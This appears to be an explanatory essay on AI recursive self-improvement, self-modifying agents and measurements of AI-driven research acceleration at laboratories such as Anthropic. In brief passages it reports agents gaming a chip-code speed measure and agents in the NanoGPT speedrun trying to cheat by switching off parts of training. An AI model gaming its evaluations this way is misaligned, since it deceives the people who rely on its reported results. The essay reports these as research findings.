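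The crossover date depends much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. If the AI systems start at the equivalent of 25 researchers instead of 50, crossover comes just six months later. Crossover takes 52 months if their contribution doubles every year instead of every six months, or if it still doubles every six months but the laboratory doubles its human staff every year.

The sum leaves out a lot. Most importantly, it assumes the doubling time instead of explaining it. In a real loop, extra research might shorten the doubling time, and harder problems might lengthen it. So the sum gives a date for when AI does most of the work, but it can't tell us whether progress will keep speeding up. A laboratory could pass crossover and still slow down because recalcitrance was rising faster than optimisation power. (For the present, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback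 loops are too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.)

The sum also treats people and AI as interchangeable, but AI systems that do as much coding as 1,000 programmers can't necessarily replace the fifty people who decide what is worth coding. It also leaves out the competition for chips between the AI systems doing the research and the experiments they run.

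Finally, Bostrom's definition compares the system's own efforts with everyone else's, not just the laboratory's. That includes the work of chip designers and of academics whose papers the laboratory reads. If these outsiders contribute as much as another 9,000 researchers, crossover takes 46 months.

### Could one team pull ahead?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in late 2008. Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that are unusually good at improving each other. It keeps the main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that tools help improve tools, and that this sometimes sets off a burst of growth. But the bursts usually run out quickly, and he counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked why an investor would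 believe that UberTool had found the next one.

Hanson's test case was Engelbart, who understood very early what computer tools could do and had a skilled team, but came nowhere near taking over the world. Hanson argued that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why, if the need for so many small insights stopped Engelbart, it wouldn't also stop a small team with an AI.

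Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He borrowed the term k from nuclear physics and argued that it was below 1, meaning that each improvement led to less than one further improvement on average. A computer might make its user 10% better at some problems, but "the mouse doesn't run off and write better mice", and other people could use the ideas too. He added that the outcome might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

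Hanson found the 10% hard to believe, even for the task of creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that gains count only if they go into making still better tools. That's true, but Hanson had asked about exactly that task, and the 10% was only a guess.

Hanson listed factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest, and Yudkowsky accepted all of them. The gap tends to be wide when a few design choices matter most, or when winning once makes it easier to win again. It tends to be narrow when information leaks, when competitors share standards, and when they need each other's products. Hanson thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than earlier innovations mainly because information had come to leak more easily. Yudkowsky added one more factor, "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes its input.

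Today's laboratories fit parts of both pictures. Ball describes most of their research as a grind for small and medium-sized gains, much as Hanson would expect. But a laboratory with a hundred thousand AI workers might find the thousands of small insights without a large outside community. Recursivity is also high, since a laboratory can put a new model to work on research almost at once.

Companies also try to stop the leaks. Anthropic commissioned METR to assess how much AI was speeding up its research. Salvaggio reports that Anthropic then redacted the most useful evidence, saying it might help other companies develop similar techniques.

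The size of a lead depends on how quickly rivals can copy advances compared with how quickly the leader completes each round of its self-improvement loop. Suppose copying an advance takes six months and each round takes three, so the leader stays two rounds ahead. If each round improves its AI's capability by 10%, the lead is 21%, which rivals could probably tolerate, but if each round doubles capability, the leader's AI is four times as capable as theirs.

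### A laboratory or a whole field?

Some recent writers think it is a mistake to focus on one team or one machine. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of combining many minds, such as language and bureaucracy, rather than from upgrades to individual minds. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding what the accounting system did for the economy.

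They find something similar inside current models. In an earlier study, they and their co-workers found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out their reasoning before they answer, often reason in a way that resembles a debate, with different perspectives questioning and checking each other. The researchers prompted for this conversation and amplified it, and concluded that it helped the models solve hard problems accurately. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers also produced more of it. So Evans and colleagues expect progress to come from richer societies of people and agents, in which an agent might copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and combine their results.

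This is quite a good description of a laboratory where each researcher directs a team of agents. But they say their "intelligence explosion" is in a very real sense already here. They don't mean years of progress in months, and they don't estimate how fast anything is growing. They also argue that policies against a single dominant superintelligence target a technology that may never exist. That conclusion seems too quick, because although a society of a million agents is plural in one sense, a single company could own all of them and still pull ahead of everyone else.

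Burtsev offers a more exact version of the collective view. He treats the laboratory, including its people, as the system that improves, and defines a reproduction number for it:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{AI}} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly better AI raises research productivity, $\chi$ is operational closure and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If the result is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effects fade.

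Laboratories also learn from each other, by hiring each other's staff, reusing software and watching what competitors do. Take three identical laboratories, each with a reproduction number of 0.6. If they share nothing, an improvement of 1 unit leads to 0.6 in the next cycle, then 0.36, then 0.22. Now suppose that each also gains 0.25 from every unit of improvement at each of the other two. If all three start with 1 unit, each gets 0.6 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.1 in the next cycle, then 1.21, then 1.33. The field amplifies its own improvements although no laboratory in it could do so alone. (For unequal laboratories, Burtsev puts the numbers in a matrix and checks whether its largest eigenvalue is above 1.)

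He then simulates three arrangements and measures the time from broad competence to a much higher level of capability. Closed laboratories with little exchange take 6.1 years. Competing blocs that put in 20% more effort, but pass on advances slowly, take 4.5 years. An open field takes 2.8 years, even with 20% less effort than the closed laboratories. Burtsev chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanisms and says nobody has direct estimates of the most important parameters, so these times aren't forecasts.

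The mechanism still matters because an inspector who checked every laboratory separately, and found each one below the threshold, couldn't conclude that the field as a whole was below it. Secrecy weakens the loop that runs through the whole field, but it also helps the leading laboratory stay ahead.

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. Any loop needs a signal that separates better from worse, and something has to produce that signal and change it when it stops being useful. Automatic tests can often provide it for code, but for a research agenda it still comes largely from people. He adds that the agents in a swarm are copies with the same training, so they tend to converge on the same tasks. This is also a problem for Evans and colleagues, because copies of one model may not bring many different perspectives.

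His best evidence is an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers and asked the people who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents coped with the engineering but did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising when to start again. Chan and colleagues' evidence that AI can sometimes pick promising ideas better than experts counts against his view, but choosing among existing ideas is easier than coming up with them.

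Salvaggio's objection is strongest against the seed AI, which has no people to supply judgement once its own signal fails. A laboratory can start the process without solving this problem, because its researchers can keep supplying the judgement that its models lack. The process then can't go much faster than those researchers can judge.

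## What have self-modifying programs achieved?

A program that improves itself without human help has to evaluate its own changes. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the rewrite would help. The design remains theoretical, and the self-modifying programs people have built mostly test their changes instead.

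Several of these programs have made large gains at particular tasks, such as fixing software bugs, but there is much less evidence that any of them became better at improving itself. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese site Huxiu, sets two conditions for recursive self-improvement. The change must carry over into later runs, and the improved system must be able to keep improving. Many programs meet the first condition, but few teams have tested whether theirs meet the second.

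### The Gödel machine

The machine starts with a program for solving problems, a score to maximise and a list of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code and what its designers know about the world it will run in. It then works like this:

1. Run the current program.
2. Meanwhile, search for a proof that some particular rewrite would lead to a higher expected score than leaving the code alone.
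3. On finding a proof, make the rewrite.
4. Continue with the new code, which may include a new way of searching for proofs.

If the machine leaves its code alone, it might still find a better rewrite later, so it wouldn't make a small gain that rules out a bigger one. If the axioms are true, every rewrite raises the expected score.

Useful proofs are very hard to find. A machine might well prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results in fewer steps. But to prove that a new strategy would make it better at AI research, it would need axioms that describe AI research, and nobody knows how to write those. The number of possible proofs to search is also enormous. An alphabet of 20 symbols gives about $10^{65}$ strings of 50 symbols, and a proof about a large program would be far longer than 50 symbols. Even a clever search that skips most of the strings leaves far too many to check.

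Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that some true statements cannot be proved from a given set of axioms, so the machine might have to pass up some helpful rewrites. (Proving that it can trust its successor's proofs is harder still for a system.) In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call such proofs "generally impractical" and note that later designs use evaluation instead.

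### Replacing proof with tests

A test is weaker than a proof, because a change that helps on the test may not help elsewhere, but a test needs no axioms.

Eric Zelikman and colleagues built the Self-Taught Optimizer in 2023. It changes its scaffold, which is the code around a language model that decides what to ask the model and what to do with the answers. The model's weights stay the same. The scaffold starts as a short "improver" that asks the model for better versions of a program, scores them and returns the best one. The loop is:

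1. Give the improver its own code to improve.
2. Score each new version by how well it improves other programs.
3. Keep the best version and use it for the next round.

The score in this case measured how well the program could make improvements. With GPT-4 as the model, the improver came up with known search methods, such as genetic algorithms, and beat the original improver on new tasks. With the weaker GPT-3.5, it got worse on average, so self-modification can damage a program if the model behind it isn't good enough.

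The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, also changes only the scaffold. It keeps an archive of coding agents, so that a version with a mediocre score can still have useful descendants:

1. Pick an agent from the archive, with a preference for high scorers.
2. Have it study a task it failed and change its own code.
3. Test the new agent on programming tasks.
4. Add it to the archive if it still works, and repeat.

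The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The gains were smaller in a version where the original agent made all the changes, which is some evidence that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. But each run is expensive, so there were few to compare.

A later re-run casts doubt on how general the gains are. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a newer model on 60 tasks from a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its score rose from 60.0% to 86.7%. On two other programming benchmarks, though, the final agents did slightly worse than the one they started from, at 63.3% and 62.7% compared with 64.0% on each. (With a second model, they gained six points on one of these benchmarks and nothing on the other.)

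SEAL, from Adam Zweiger and colleagues in 2025, changes a model's training data and, through that, its weights:

1. The model reads a passage and writes its own study notes.
2. A training program adjusts the model's weights using the notes.
3. A test asks questions about the passage without showing it.
4. Further training rewards the kinds of notes that led to good answers.

After training on the passage alone, the model answered 33.5% of the questions correctly. Training on its first attempts at notes as well raised this to 39.7%, and after two rounds of rewards it reached 47.0%. So it became better at teaching itself, at least for this kind of task. But when it learned several passages in a row, it tended to forget the earlier ones.

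Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves algorithms outside itself:

1. A person supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it.
2. Google's Gemini models propose edits.
3. The scorer tests the results.
4. The best programs go into a database that supplies examples for the next round of prompts.

AlphaEvolve made a key piece of the code for training Gemini 23% faster and found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide compute (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026, *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*). AlphaEvolve therefore helped to train the models it runs on, but this feedback is weak. Google reported that the faster code cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If each generation of Gemini cut it by another 1%, halving the training time would take 69 generations.

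### Is the improved agent a better improver?

Srikanth and colleagues tried to find out. They work at Weco AI, which makes research agents, and their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent keeps editing code to raise its score on a task, such as training a model to make predictions, until it has spent a set budget. In the outer loop, another agent edits the inner one:

1. The outer agent reads earlier versions of the inner agent and their grades, then proposes a rewrite.
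2. The new version attempts a range of tasks on the usual budget.
3. Hidden tests grade its solutions.
4. If it gets the best grade so far, it becomes the version that the outer agent edits next.

In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which set a new best grade. These raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, while an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Every version had the same budget, so a larger budget doesn't explain the gain. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the tasks used to choose the rewrites.

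On a separate set of tasks, agents tried to make small pieces of chip code run faster, and the researchers checked whether the speedups held up in a real training program. The rate at which the agents gamed the measure fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for that.

The engineers' agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run and stayed the same throughout, while the inner agent it rewrote got better at AI research tasks. Huxiu wrongly says each improved version took over the next round of improvement.

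In an experiment called the "ignition test", Srikanth and colleagues put a self-improved agent in the outer loop. They compared it with the engineers' agent, running each three times for 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the self-improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The self-improved agent seemed to get near its final grade sooner, after about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

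Matching the product of two years of engineering is impressive, but progress would speed up only if the new agent were better at improving agents than the one that made it. This test couldn't show whether it was.

### What the testing costs

An improvement can also take more resources than it is worth. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) counted the tokens (fragments of text that a model reads or writes) that agents used on both self-improvement and their actual tasks. They compared three elaborate methods with a very simple one, in which the agent keeps a short note of lessons from its failures.

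The simple method was at least as accurate as the elaborate ones in all four settings, and it used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. In one setting, an elaborate method called Meta-Harness used 763 million tokens and solved 77.5% of the tasks, while the note-taking agent used 215 million and solved 78.7%. Most of the extra tokens went to testing, which accounted for 75% to 94% of the tokens the three elaborate methods used for self-improvement.

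These were short trials, though. One set had 89 tasks, and the other had 105, but the agents had to start afresh after every 15, so an expensive improvement had few tasks over which to recover its cost. A company that planned to use an agent on a million tasks could afford much more testing. The study also didn't include AIDE².

Ren and colleagues found a way to do without most of the testing. Their system, ELITE, changes a coding agent's scaffold like this:

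1. The system examines the agent's code and proposes seven improvements.
2. It builds each one separately, on a copy of the agent.
3. Simple checks throw out copies that don't run properly.
4. The system compares the remaining copies' code and combines the ideas that work together.
5. If the combined version passes stricter checks, it replaces the old agent.

None of these checks measures how well an agent does programming tasks. Yet ELITE's score on the 60 tasks rose from 60.0% to 85.6%, almost as high as the Darwin Gödel Machine's. ELITE took about 5 hours, compared with 43 for the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also gained 9.3 and 5.3 points on the two benchmarks where the Darwin Gödel Machine's scores had fallen. This may be because ELITE wasn't given its scores on the 60 tasks, so it couldn't tailor its changes to those tasks. Without the simple checks, however, the final agents were worse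 than the original.

Ren and colleagues measured how good the agents were at programming, not at improving agents. In the run they describe in most detail, the first successful update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%. Four more updates added only five points in total, with two setbacks on the way. These small gains might suggest that each version wasn't much better than the last at finding improvements, but a score of 81.7% also left little room for larger gains.

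### A model that edits its own weights

Apart from SEAL, none of these programs changed the weights of the model it ran on, and SEAL used an ordinary training procedure to do it. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, blocked training altogether and let a model edit its weights directly. The model was Qwen3.5 27B, which has 27 billion weights. Each session went roughly like this:

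1. The model receives its graded answers to practice maths problems.
2. It writes code that changes some of its weights.
3. It compares its edited and unedited versions on the same problems, and revises or drops the edit.
4. After a final check on problems it hasn't used, it submits the edit or withdraws.

The model withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Before the edit, the model often kept writing until it ran out of tokens, sometimes repeating one sentence hundreds of times. It did this less after the edit, so at least part of the gain probably came from finishing more answers rather than from reasoning better.

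It also partly repaired a copy of itself that the researchers had damaged, raising the copy's accuracy from zero to 33%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. Smaller models from the same family did much worse. One with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Each of the eight sessions in Fan and colleagues' experiment started from the original weights, and each new edit replaced the previous one. The sessions were separate attempts at the same job, so although Fan and colleagues write that accuracy "only rises" over them, the model was not building on its own improvements. They leave it to future work to have an edited model edit itself again, so their results show that a model can make itself better at maths but don't establish whether it can make itself better at editing.

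### An automated researcher

The AI Scientist is an automated pipeline that does research on AI without changing itself. A paper it produced passed peer review at a workshop. Chris Lu and co-authors described the pipeline in *Nature* in March 2026.

The team submitted three of its papers to the workshop, which was part of a leading machine-learning conference, and only that one scored well enough to be accepted. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does, and the team itself judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. The papers didn't lead to a better AI Scientist, so this was automated research but not self-improvement.

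### How much do agents add to people's work?

In July 2026 METR published a way to compare agents' improvements with people's. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget with which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more with a smaller budget, and the person would achieve more with a larger one.

METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become...*, contestants have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, a 33-fold speed-up achieved in 82 steps. METR interviewed two leading contributors and had an AI model estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up, or about $2,500 at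 $150 an hour. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

METR stresses that the figure of $2,500 for a 1% gain is very uncertain. It is also hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that all the human work was worth $250,000. A 33-fold speed-up is about 350 successive gains of 1%, which would cost nearly $900,000 at that price. Perhaps the early gains were much cheaper.

Six AI models then worked alone on an already fast version from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. At METR's price for human work, $10,000 would have bought a gain of about 4%. The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

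The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but he described most of them as adjustments to settings. The agents also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

Newer models may do much better. In *TasteVal* (2026), a comparison of AI systems with human experts at experimental research, Claude Opus 5.5 got better results than the experts on four tasks, and at lower cost. It stayed ahead at every budget the researchers observed, so they couldn't calculate an expenditure horizon. But the speedrun wasn't one of those tasks. People had been working on it for nearly two years before METR's agents started, so Opus 5.5 might find much less to improve there.

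Both studies compare agents with people, but most researchers use agents as tools. Neither measures how much faster a researcher works with an agent, which matters more for AI's current effect on laboratories.

### Why the gains flatten

Cunningham and Shetty, who work at METR, compare improving an algorithm to picking apples from a tree. A person can reach every apple, while an agent picks faster but reaches only the low ones. They write this as:

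$$\text{apples left} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)\, e^{-r_H x_H}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of apples that the agent can reach. Spending is $x_H$ on people and $x_A$ on agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which each finds apples per dollar. The first term counts the low apples, which both can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can reach.

Suppose agents can reach half the apples and pick them ten times as fast as people for the same money, and that $100,000 of human work leaves 37% of the apples on the tree.

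| Spending | Apples left by people alone | Apples left by agents alone |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 90% | 68% |
| $50,000 | 61% | 50% |
| $69,000 | 50% | 50% |
| $100,000 | 37% | 50% |
| $200,000 | 14% | 50% |

The agents are far ahead at first, but after $50,000 they have almost nothing left to pick. People catch up at about $69,000, which is the expenditure horizon. With a large budget, the best plan is to spend the first $22,000 on agents and the rest on people. An agent that started after that first $22,000 would have an expenditure horizon of zero. This is why Cunningham and Shetty say two agents are not as good as two people, even if one agent is as good as one person.

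In this model, progress jumps when a new generation of agents can take improvements further, and then the gains run out. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 agents could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week. Elsewhere in the same note they say a month, on "a very loose reading of the evidence".

The speedrun shows the difference between improvements that are easy to find and those that are hard to find. One human contribution, a new training method called Muon, cut the training time by 21%, and developers have since used it in much larger models. Two changes from AI systems cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%. In a similar project, Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes over two days. Around 20 worked, and together they made training about 11% faster, but they were mostly adjustments to settings.

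The model fits this evidence well, partly because it could fit almost any evidence. It defines a low apple as one that an agent can pick, so it can account both for an agent stalling (the remaining apples were high) and for Opus 5.5 continuing to beat the experts (the apples were low). It would yield a real prediction only if someone said beforehand which improvements are within an agent's reach.

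Cunningham and Shetty also extend the model to recursive self-improvement, by supposing that agents grow taller as the total number of apples picked rises. Extra height brings new apples within reach, and those apples add more height. As with Burtsev's reproduction number, growth sustains itself if each extra centimetre of reach yields enough apples to add more than another centimetre, and dies out if it yields fewer. The outcome therefore depends on how many apples are just above the agents' present reach, which nobody has measured.

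Cunningham and Shetty call this version a "proof of concept". It leaves out the compute needed for experiments, and it assumes that people's discoveries never create new low apples. They probably do, since a new training method such as Muon comes with new settings to adjust. Agents could then remain useful for much longer, but they would depend on people to keep finding new methods.

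## How much has AI sped up the making of AI?

A laboratory can measure what share of its work AI does, how much more its researchers get done with AI, or how fast its models improve. These measures are easy to confuse and can differ widely. Suppose AI writes 80% of a laboratory's code. If the staff now write a fifth as much code as before, the laboratory's total output hasn't changed. If they write as much as before, it produces five times as much. Even then, the next model might not arrive any sooner, because the laboratory may have been short of chips or good ideas rather than code.

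According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff with access to the company's most capable internal model rated themselves in October 2026 as about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. METR, which had just spent 11 weeks studying the company, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they used to, which could be true even if the staff's ratings were accurate.

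### The share of the work

Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, in February 2025. These figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the June 2026 piece in which Favaro and Clark wrote that "we are not there yet". Tom's Hardware points out that the figures are unaudited and were published days after Anthropic filed to go public, when the company had good reason to want to look impressive.

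In September Anthropic published a measure that covers more than code, an index of how far it has automated its AI research and development. At the level called AL4, Claude "leads" a piece of work and people supervise it. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and they might count too much work as led by Claude.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is as easy to hand over as the first quarter was. If agents take on the easiest tasks first, as in Cunningham and Shetty's model, the remaining work will be harder to hand over.

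In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI similarly announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can work under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. People had to step in during more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. Whether such a task counts as AI's work or a person's is partly a matter of judgment, which is another reason to be careful with any figure for AI's share.

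Anthropic also tests each new Claude model on a research task, which is to make the code for training a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

In that test, people set both the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic gave Claude more freedom in another project, which asked a team of agents how a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one and let them propose and test their own ideas. Success was measured by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of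 compute. However, the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

Agents have done much worse without that kind of help. Kirgis and co-authors published the experiment with unpublished papers that Salvaggio cites in July 2026. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. Two papers is a tiny sample, but Anthropic's agents had a score to raise, so they could tell whether they were making progress, and that may explain much of the difference.

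Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's judgement is improving too. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the researcher went in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the human choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview beat it 64% of the time.

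Anthropic acknowledges that it deliberately picked moments when the researcher had made a poor choice, so these percentages don't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than a researcher. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative, unless it only reflects the judge favouring suggestions from models that reason as it does.

### The productivity of researchers

Anthropic's most quoted figure is that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though elsewhere in the same piece the comparison is with 2021 to 2025. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

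Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard economic models to the figure, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025. All of the models implied that coding agents had more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagree. Kwa also says that Claude checked his mathematics but no second person did.

A simple version shows where a number like this can come from. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does:

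$$\text{research} = \text{code}^{c} \times \text{everything else}^{1-c}$$

Here $c$ is the importance of code. If $c$ is one-third and everything else stays the same, eight times as much code gives $8^{1/3} = 2$ times as much research. If $c$ is one-half, it gives 2.8 times as much. Researchers might do better, because they can spend the time they save on other things. But if Claude takes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done, and with $c$ at one-third, that gives 1.6 times as much research.

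So a lot depends on the quality of the code. Anthropic's staff don't all agree, but many think Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

It also matters whether the extra code was worth writing. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so it didn't save the company four years of anyone's time.

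METR (2026) tried to allow for this in a survey of technical workers published in May, by asking separately about speed and value. Speed is how much faster a task gets done with AI, and value is how much the result matters to the worker, the team or its leaders. If AI lets you build a tool in one hour instead of ten, you are ten times as fast, but the gain in value may be small if you would never have bothered to build it without AI.

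Most estimates of productivity come from asking people how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower but finds the answer plausible.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a literal fourfold productivity gain would leave Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. The post calls a speed-up this large very unlikely.

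People can be badly wrong about how much AI helps them. METR ran a randomised trial of AI coding tools in the first half of 2025 (the abstract is in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and experts in economics and machine learning predicted nearly 40%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards they thought it had cut their time by 20%.

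The slowdown itself is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were much weaker than the agents of 2026, and they knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. But their misjudgement is still relevant. They thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast when it had made them 0.84 times as fast, overestimating their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their fourfold gain would really be about 2.7-fold, though nobody knows whether people misjudge newer tools by more or by less.

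The trial has become difficult to repeat. When METR (2026) ran a follow-up, programmers avoided submitting tasks that they would hate to do without AI. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. If AI helps most with the tasks that people leave out, the trial will underestimate its benefits. METR thinks shorter, more intensive experiments might help, because people would be more willing to follow the rules.

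METR (2026) also criticized the use of a staff survey in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. Its review said the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. The 12-fold figure from October is even weaker evidence, because it comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, in which staff voted with emoji.

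Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, it wouldn't mean the laboratory was progressing 12 times as fast. A project might have taken ten weeks before AI, with the researcher working for five and waiting for experiments for the other five. If AI makes the researcher 12 times as fast, the work takes about three days, but the waiting still takes five weeks. The project finishes in about 5.4 weeks, only 1.8 times as fast as before.

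### The pace of progress

Public measures of AI capability began rising faster before AI was doing much AI research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as it had over the two years before, and dated the change to April 2024. At that time, Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's code. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, and with greater use of reinforcement learning.

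In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. The best fit was one straight line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast. A laboratory can therefore speed up because somebody has found a better method, without any help from AI, so faster progress alone doesn't show that recursive self-improvement has had an effect.

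Anthropic's own evidence about pace is less clear than it first looks. It reports that the length of task AI can complete used to double every seven months and now doubles every four. It illustrates this with three of its models:

| Model | Date | Length of task | Doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | a year later | 1.5 hours | 2.7 months |
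| Claude Opus 4.6 | a year after that | 12 hours | 4 months |

The doubling times in the last column, calculated from the other figures, got longer. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they give no evidence of an acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic invited METR to look at its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

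METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and compared the trends before and after October 2025. It included models that Anthropic hasn't released, three of which finished training between July and October 2026. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated the unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. METR's team worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models.

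METR's main estimate is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
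| METR's estimates with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's estimate with every developer's models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

Mowshowitz says that if you look only at public models, you can argue that Anthropic made one big jump with Mythos and then went back to its old pace. The newer, unreleased models continue the faster trend, which makes that explanation much harder to defend.

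METR doesn't seem to have found what it hoped or expected to find. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team hadn't expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

The confidence interval makes the main estimate look more certain than it is. As Brinsa points out, the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the test tasks, and changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well.

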